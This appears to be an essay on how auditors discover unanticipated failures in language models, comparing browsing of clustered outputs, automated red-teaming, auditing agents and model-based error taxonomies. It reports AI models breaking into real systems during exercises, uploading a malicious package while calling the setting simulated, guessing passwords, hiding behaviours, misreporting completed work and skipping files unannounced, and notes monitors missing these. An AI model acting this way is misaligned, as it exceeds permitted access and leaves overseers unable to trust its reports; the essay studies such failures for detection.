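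Other researchers have tried to keep the prompts varied. In *Active Attacks* (2025), several earlier methods settled on prompts from a single hazard category. The paper's own method, which moves from easy failures to harder ones, reached six of 11 categories. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) adds a reward for prompts that differ from a reference set. The generator became slightly less successful at the kinds of attack it had trained on but more successful at others, and its successful prompts were more varied. With some settings, the extra reward made training collapse.

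These methods make red-teaming broader, but they measure the variety of the prompts or count categories from a fixed list. Fifty very different prompts can all reveal the same failure mode, and a kind of harm outside the 11 categories wouldn't add to the count.

### Agents with broader instructions

Auditing agents reduce the gap further because they investigate a situation instead of pursuing one harm. In October 2025, Anthropic announced *Petri*, a free tool of this kind. An agent reads a short description of a scenario, plays the users and tools in it, and talks to the target model over many turns. In tests of 14 leading models with 111 descriptions, Petri brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. A later update added 70 descriptions, partly to make unexpected behaviour more likely to surface. For the third version, Anthropic made an add-on that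 runs tests with the target's real standing instructions and software, since models that recognise a test may behave differently.

Anthropic's own audits are much larger. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes about 4,100 investigations of each model it compared, drawn from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Some scenarios are meant to produce behaviour that is surprising but not necessarily harmful. The judge scores every transcript on the same several dozen dimensions, including a catch-all for misaligned behaviour, so it could flag a failure that nobody had listed.

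The system card also lists gaps in these audits, which include few very long tasks, few situations with several AI agents, few impossible tasks, and few conversations in languages other than English. Anthropic adds that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to test such agents. The researchers trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An investigator agent then tried to find the behaviour. The agent's most effective tools used other models to generate varied prompts, which supports the work on diversity. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a good result on one set of planted failures may not carry over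 to another.

### How recent failures came to light

Several failures that became public in 2026 were discovered in other ways. In the most serious, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested models on an exercise with conflicting evidence about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted scope.

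Staff found the first three incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have reached the internet. The agent missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January, which staff didn't find until August. Anthropic then filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

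Browsing would probably have missed these incidents as well. The first three incidents involved six runs, so someone reading 150 randomly chosen transcripts out of the 141,000 would have had less than a 1 percent chance of seeing one. The search succeeded because the company knew which sign to look for.

Reading transcripts did reveal another problem, according to the system card. While training Mythos 5.1, staff noticed that some practice tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. They wrote a test for this and found that every released Claude model they tried looked for or guessed login details in every run. A further review found that about half of the computer-use tasks rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic had checked the tasks beforehand, but the older models it used were not capable enough to find some of the ways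 to cheat.

Browsing should be good at finding this kind of failure, because it was very common in one recognisable situation and nobody had written a test for it. The system card doesn't mention clustering, though, so the discovery should be credited to manual reading.

A failure can be invisible in any single output if each instance is acceptable on its own, and a judge that scores one reply at a time would miss it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and staff began to check it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included, and staff found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent.

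The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were about 27 times as common in Nerdy responses as in all responses. An auditor who gathered the Nerdy responses and looked at their most distinctive words might have noticed this, although the published figures don't show how many responses mentioned goblins.

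People outside a company can also find failures without seeing any transcripts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Fortune (2026) reports that the collective then identified more affected sites, and that the list kept growing as more researchers searched the web for traces. The company's reply, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, implies that it already knew about the wiki, so the discovery may have been new only to the public.

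We can't tell from these cases which method finds more failures, because companies are more likely to write publicly about a surprising failure than about the many that red-teaming caught before release.

### Clio

The closest thing to scatter/gather in regular use on model outputs may be Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

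1. For each conversation, the system records several facets, which are attributes such as the language, the number of turns or the task the user wanted done. A language model writes the ones that need interpretation.
2. The software computes an embedding of one facet, such as the task, and groups the conversations with k-means.
3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary without private details.
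4. A combination of k-means and prompting arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. Analysts browse the hierarchy as a tree or a map. They can colour the clusters by another facet, for example the share of refusals.

To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose summary reveals private information. Anthropic switches off both steps for safety investigations, and a few authorised staff can then trace a cluster back to individual accounts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

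Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent expected from guessing. This shows that Clio can recover topics, but a system could do equally well on this test and still scatter the invented deadlines across every category.

Clio found patterns that no single conversation revealed. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts turned out to be part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, so even a very good judge that evaluates one conversation at a time would have missed the operation. Another cluster consisted of sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. In a third case, the volume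 of traffic led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

Most of these finds are about what users did, partly because the clusters were usually based on the user's task. An auditor could use the same system to cluster by a facet such as "what the assistant told the user to do", although the paper doesn't report how well that would reveal errors.

One application did look for a model's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues wanted to know where Anthropic's classifiers for flagging harmful conversations go wrong. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked at the clusters where they didn't.

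Some clusters had many flags from the classifiers but low ratings from Claude, including requests for help with CVs, ordinary programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Other clusters had high ratings but too few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of explicit content, and they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A tester would be unlikely to think of checking Dungeons & Dragons statistics in advance, so this is good evidence that clusters can reveal unanticipated failure modes. But the researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct, so they would have missed any mistake that Claude and the classifiers shared.

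Unlike scatter/gather, Clio has a fixed hierarchy. Analysts can move down into a cluster, but they can't combine several clusters and have the software recluster the result. They sometimes did something similar, though. Before the 2024 US elections, they selected conversations about politics and voting, clustered those, and often ran Clio again when a cluster looked suspicious.

Clio has the same trouble with rare failures. Tamkin and colleagues caution that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. They present it as a complement to red-teaming, but don't compare what the two methods find. Anthropic red-teamed Claude's ability to operate a computer before releasing it in October 2024, then used Clio to look for anything the red-teaming had missed. The paper mentions improved safeguards and action against accounts, but no specific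 model failure that red-teaming had overlooked.

### People who steer the generator

An auditor can use both a person and a generator. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tested AdaTest++, a tool in which a language model proposes tests and a person decides where to look next. The person runs the proposed tests, marks each result as a pass, a failure or "not sure", and sorts the tests into folders. The language model then suggests variations on the saved tests.

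An earlier version, AdaTest, gave users little control over the suggestions. Rastogi and colleagues added a box where users can ask for tests in ordinary language, and a tree that shows the number of passes and failures in each folder. They also watched six researchers with long experience of harmful algorithms use a prototype, and turned the researchers' strategies into reusable prompts. One researcher noticed that a sentiment-detection program misclassified "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misclassify any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. A reusable prompt lets less experienced users generate a batch of such sentences.

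Six people from a technology company then used the finished tool for half an hour each. Three looked for identity-based bias in a commercial sentiment program, and three looked for false answers from a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. Together they found failures on 26 topics, averaging 0.83 failures a minute. The bot's testers found an average of 19.6 failures each. They wrote 7.3 of those tests themselves, and the language model produced 5 as variations on existing tests and 7.3 from the reusable prompts.

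Participants made some discoveries by noticing something odd while looking for something else. One saw that the bot sometimes just restated the question as its answer, and opened a new folder for this. Another came across a wrong answer about the legal drinking age in Texas. One began with simple arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was nearby. A judge with a fixed list of harms might not have scored any of these as failures.

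The study had no comparison group, and the participants decided for themselves what counted as a failure, which included the answer that the best band is "probably Radiohead". GPT-3 was far more error-prone than current models, so testers today are unlikely to find a failure a minute. AdaTest++ and scatter/gather could work well together. An auditor who finds one invented deadline by browsing could ask a generator for 50 more questions about deadlines, including ones that no customer has asked yet.

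### What each method leaves out

Browsing can't reveal a failure that none of the sampled prompts trigger. For example, the broadband assistant might give out account details only when a customer writes in a particular format that no customer in the sample used. Automated red-teaming can generate prompts in that format, but it needs some early successes to learn from. If one prompt in 1,000 works, a group of 16 contains a success only 1.6 percent of the time, and the generator learns nothing from the other groups because every advantage is zero. In Tava's experiment, the share of groups that the generator learned from rose from 39 percent at the start to 89 percent by the end. Red-teaming therefore finds rare triggers best when similar prompts occasionally work or when the operator starts with a good guess.

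Both methods tend to miss errors in answers that look correct. An invented deadline in a fluent answer looks real to an auditor who doesn't check the company's terms, and to a judge that doesn't have them. A judge given the terms could check every answer, whereas an auditor can check only the ones they read. But someone has to anticipate that kind of error to know that the judge needs the terms.

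A model can also hide a failure or make it sound harmless. Anthropic's system card reports that in 0.18 percent of Mythos 5.1's training runs on one set of tasks, the model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. An auditor who clusters only final answers would see a claim of success each time. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list that scores cases for deception, includes five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the listed agents effectively erased the evidence from their logs, so an auditor with the full transcripts could still find it.

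Full transcripts can mislead too. In the worst of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. A language model that writes cluster digests could make the same mistake and describe the upload as a harmless exercise. The auditor should therefore cluster the model's actions separately from its explanations.

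The same investigation shows that a small cluster can matter most. Anthropic took training episodes in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a rule and sorted them into eight kinds. In the largest, which made up 42.1 percent, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check something. The excuse from the PyPI incident, "This isn't real", made up only 0.5 percent, so an auditor who gathered the largest clusters would have missed it.

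Automated red-teaming is weakest at finding harms that nobody has named and patterns that only appear across many outputs, such as the goblins or the coordinated accounts. A judge with broad criteria can catch some of the unnamed harms. It will still miss the patterns if it scores each conversation separately, though software could also analyse the whole collection without a person.

### A fair trial

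A trial could settle much of this by comparing browsing with automated red-teaming and with auditors who read random outputs without clusters. The random-reading group is necessary because people found the password-guessing problem by manual reading, so anything found by browsing might be due to the reading rather than the clusters.

The trial should include planted failures, because only then do the organisers know how many there are to find. There is a precedent in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams to discover it without being told what it was. Three teams succeeded. Sheshadri and colleagues' models could supply some of the planted behaviours, but the organisers would need a mixture, since each kind favours a different method:

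| Planted failure | Method it probably favours |
|---|---|
| A wrong fee in one billing answer in 50 | Browsing by subject |
| An invented source in one answer in 100, on any subject | Browsing by conduct |
| Leaked account details after an unusual form of request | Red-teaming |
| A false claim to have completed a task | Any method that checks the record of actions |

Planted failures are easier to count than natural ones, but they may be unrealistic, and their designers can name them in advance. So the trial should also use a model with no planted failures. Before the trial, the organisers would list every failure mode that the developer's tests, classifiers and published reports already cover. Only failure modes missing from that list would count as new.

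All three groups need the same budget of staff time and computing. The browsing group's budget covers generating the outputs, computing the embeddings and checking facts. The red-teaming group needs staff hours to write scenarios and read what the judge flags. It should use a current auditing agent with a broad judge, since beating an outdated generator would prove little. If the browsing group gets the company's terms to check answers against, the judge should get them too.

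The main measure would be the number of confirmed new failure modes. Referees who don't know which group made a discovery would test each suspected failure mode on fresh outputs, merge duplicates and rate how serious the harm is. Otherwise a group could do well by reporting ten versions of the same trivial mistake.

The organisers should also run the red-teaming twice, because any two searches will find somewhat different things. Suppose the first red-teaming run finds 12 failure modes, and the browsers find nine, five of which the first run missed. If a second red-teaming run finds four that the first one missed, then most of the browsers' advantage may come from searching again.

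The number of auditors matters as well. If individual auditors find failure modes at random, with an average of a in one group and b in the other, then a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs about

7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

auditors per group. If random readers find two new failure modes each and browsers find three, that means about 40 auditors in each group. If browsers find four, 12 are enough. Real auditors differ in skill, so the true numbers would be higher. Having each auditor use both methods on different models, in random order, would reduce them again.

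## Can a language model do the browsing instead?

The auditors' time is a large part of the cost of such a trial, and of any audit. Language models can already read the outputs and describe the clusters, so a person's main jobs in scatter/gather are deciding which cluster is odd and naming a failure that had no name. In the broadband example, the auditor doubted the first invented deadline, checked it against the terms and described the failure mode.

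Both jobs depend on knowing what the assistant should have done. Several systems now give both to a model. Most have recovered failures that people already knew about, but there is much less evidence that they find new ones.

### Sorting robot failures

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, describe a system that turns recordings of failed robot tasks into a list of failure modes:

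1. Software selects frames from around the moment of failure, and a model that can interpret images explains what went wrong.
2. A language model groups the explanations and names each group. It does this several times with differently worded instructions, then merges the results.
3. The language model assigns each failure to the groups that fit and sets aside any that fit none.

Gupta and colleagues tested the system on RoboFail, a set of failed kitchen tasks for which experts had defined eight failure modes. They gave the same explanations to BERTopic, a standard tool that clusters texts by their embeddings and describes each cluster with keywords, and to a version of BERTopic in which a language model writes the descriptions. A model then scored, from 0 to 1, how similar each discovered group was to each expert failure mode. Coverage is the highest score for each expert mode, averaged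 over the eight modes. Precision is the highest score for each discovered group, averaged over the groups.

| Method | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.625 | 0.785 |
| BERTopic with model-written descriptions | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| New system, average of single runs | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| New system, merged runs | 1.000 | 0.920 |

The merged runs covered all eight modes. BERTopic's clusters were much vaguer, and the keywords for one began "the, water, to, mug, pot". Its model-written descriptions included both "Robot planning failures" and "Flawed robot plans", which are too similar to help a reader choose between the two.

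But the system didn't have to notice that anything was wrong, because every recording showed a known failure with its time marked. The scores are also less independent than they look, since the same model, o4-mini, formed the groups and judged them. A good list of failure modes can also be built from faulty explanations. A model judged that 76 percent of the explanations for the simulated videos agreed with the experts', but only 57 percent of those for the real robot did. Gupta and colleagues warn of explanations that are plausible but incorrect.

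They also tried the system on 1,500 dashcam videos and a simulated office robot. The groups from the videos resembled an official American list of crash types, and several groups for the robot, such as glass doors and featureless walls, matched failures that researchers had already found by hand. The most convincing result is a drop in the robot's failure rate, which doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Extra training data from the situations the system had identified as risky cut the rate from 46 to 18 percent, while the same amount of data collected evenly cut it only to 34 percent.

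### Naming the errors of 83 models

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* applies a similar idea to language models. ErrorMap is the method, and ErrorAtlas is the list of error types it produced. An analyst model receives a wrong answer with the question and, where available, the correct answer and other models' successful attempts. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the wrong answer against that list, and gives the first major error a short label. A model then reads the labels in batches, proposes and revises categories, and assigns each error to a category. It can repeat this within every category, much like a scatter/gather session that opens every branch.

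The researchers ran ErrorMap on about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and got 17 categories. Most were familiar, such as computation errors and unjustified refusals. The second most common category was "Missing Required Element", for answers that leave out something the user asked for. The researchers read examples from this category, searched earlier work, and found little discussion of it outside research on retrieval. This is a partial success at finding something new. The model grouped and named the errors, and people confirmed that the pattern was real and neglected, but incomplete answers would surprise few chatbot users.

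ErrorMap also roughly reproduced an earlier human analysis of GPT-4o's errors on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. However, the human analysts had put 10 percent of the errors under "other", a category ErrorMap didn't have. ErrorAtlas also leaves out rare categories. Both choices make the list tidier, but an auditor looking for an unanticipated failure mode would want to read the errors that are rare or fit no named category.

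The main check on the categories was easy to pass. A second model received an error, its assigned category and another category picked at random, and chose the assigned one 92 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the random category is often plainly wrong, such as "Inappropriate Refusal" for an arithmetic slip.

Models often give clusters vague names. One simple remedy, described in *The Collaboration Tax*, is to forbid generic words such as "verification", "communicate" and "calculation" in cluster names. The model then has to describe concrete behaviour, as in "moved without confirming layout". An auditor could ban "inaccurate information" in the same way.

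### Listing features instead of failures

These systems and Huang and colleagues' ProbeLLM tool start from known failures, but LLM-driven feature discovery doesn't. It splits each transcript into the user's messages, the model's reasoning and the model's responses. A language model reads one piece at a time and lists 10 to 20 notable features, such as "uses emojis" or "hallucinates tool call". Software then clusters the features instead of the transcripts, and a model reads 100 random features from each cluster and names it. One transcript can therefore appear in many clusters, and a behavior that occurs across all subjects can get its own cluster.

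In a short trial on 100,000 chat transcripts, the clusters described several behaviours of Google's Gemini. In its reasoning, Gemini sometimes considered how many tokens it had left, questioned whether a scenario was real or a role-play, or got stuck in a loop. A language model also rated how interesting each cluster would be to a safety researcher. But the trial didn't compare the clusters with a list of known failures or confirm them on fresh transcripts. The instructions also included a sample feature worded slightly differently from "displays evaluation awareness", which was a hint to look for doubts about whether a scenario was real.

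The method's developers then tried to predict from the user's messages when each behaviour would occur. This mostly failed, except in obvious cases such as responses about web error codes after a question about programming interfaces. Splitting the transcripts also removes context, so a model that sees only the response can list "gives a deadline" as a feature but can't check whether the answer fits the question.

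### What automation saves

In the broadband example, following every path through the clusters took up to 92.5 hours of reading. A model can read all 10,000 answers, which would cost about five dollars at the price of Anthropic's Clio run. It can also open every branch and repeat the process with different instructions. Gupta and colleagues raised their coverage from 0.9 in single runs to 1 by merging several.

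Models also do well at reducing failures that have already been described and can be measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas. But public benchmarks already existed for these failures, so the agents could measure every attempt, which isn't possible with a failure that nobody has described.

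An auditor should also check that the model has read everything. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it didn't tell the user. When agents skipped files without saying so, they missed planted defects almost twice as often as when they opened every file. It is therefore safer to have an ordinary program send each output to the model separately and count the replies than to ask an agent to go through a folder.

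### Picking out what matters

Having a model read everything is of little use if it then picks the wrong cluster. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The first weakness would affect the choice of clusters, and the second would affect any check in which a model grades its own categories.

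*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' responses too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra presented this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a flaw in its own set-up. A model browsing an auditor's collection could similarly find a cluster of answers that break off halfway and report a failure mode, when the auditor's settings had cut them short.

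Neither test involved browsing clusters, and both covered the work of a single organisation. Models are also improving quickly. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that need judgement, such as choosing the odd cluster. People aren't consistent at choosing it either, as their differing descriptions of the image groups showed.

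### Shared blind spots

A model may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. For example, if two models learned from similar text that contracts usually end on a fixed day of the month, one may fail to flag a deadline that the other invented.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

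p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the audited model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the analyst accepts 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5 percent of false claims, so the analyst would miss 5 percent of the audited model's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 2.9 percent, and the analyst would miss 29 percent of the audited model's errors.

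That correlation is the average Gorbett and colleagues found for two models from the same family, in a study of 15 open models and five sets of claims. For models from different families it was 0.26, which would still leave the analyst missing 22 percent. In the actual data, using different families made even less difference. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Both methods used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, but the models' written verdicts had similarly correlated errors.

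Using another company's model still makes sense, but it offers less protection than one might expect. The analyst's accuracy can matter more. In the example, halving the analyst's error rate to 2.5 percent while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the share of errors missed to 19 percent. However, better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend.

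Adding more models to the panel helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Adding another kind of grader may not help either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and specialised decision models make correlated errors.

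*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to naming failures, using schoolchildren's mistakes in maths. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read 100 excerpts from maths lessons and chose one of five reasons for a pupil's mistake, or "not applicable" if there was too little information. Two people did the same and then settled their differences. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more than chance.

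| Who was compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people, before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model with the people's final labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Each model with another model | 0.755 to 0.781 |

The models agreed with each other far more than with the people, and they tended to report gaps in understanding that the people did not. An auditor who saw three models give the same diagnosis would be too confident in it. Still, the models matched the final labels about as well as the two people had first matched each other, so these results aren't evidence that one person would have done better. All three models were given the same prompt and 17 examples, which may have made their answers more alike.

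An auditor can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answer. The auditor gives a model two opposite claims in separate prompts, such as "the terms contain this deadline" and "the terms do not contain this deadline". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. When Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs of models, contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models had accepted in writing. In the remaining cases, at least one model was consistently wrong, which this test cannot distinguish from being consistently right.

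In all these studies, models judged individual items. None gave a model a collection of another model's outputs and counted the unanticipated failure modes it missed because the two models shared a blind spot. This risk is probably smaller when the analyst model has the company's terms and can compare the texts instead of relying on what it learned in training.

### Dividing the work

The evidence favours having the model read and group everything while a person decides what matters. For the broadband audit, the model would read each of the 10,000 answers with its prompt and the terms, describe what the assistant did, and name the clusters. It should be allowed to reply that it can't tell, because Cohn and colleagues found that models may diagnose a failure even when the evidence doesn't support one. The auditor would then read examples from the clusters, including answers that didn't fit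 elsewhere, choose which clusters to pursue, and rename them where necessary.

The auditor also needs to read a random sample of the answers the model passed. Suppose the model flags 300 answers and passes 9,700, and the auditor reads 300 of the passed answers without seeing the model's reasons. If 2 percent of the passed answers share a fault the model missed, the auditor will almost certainly see a case. But if the model has passed all ten invented deadlines, the chance of seeing one is only 27 percent, so this check can't be relied on to find rare faults.

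When the auditor and the model disagree, a second person can read the answer and the terms. The two people in the tutoring study settled 29 disputed labels in about 90 minutes, roughly three minutes each. If the model was wrong, the auditor adds the case to the model's instructions and has it reread all 10,000 answers. A single example can make a large difference, as it did for the grader that Zhong and colleagues tested.
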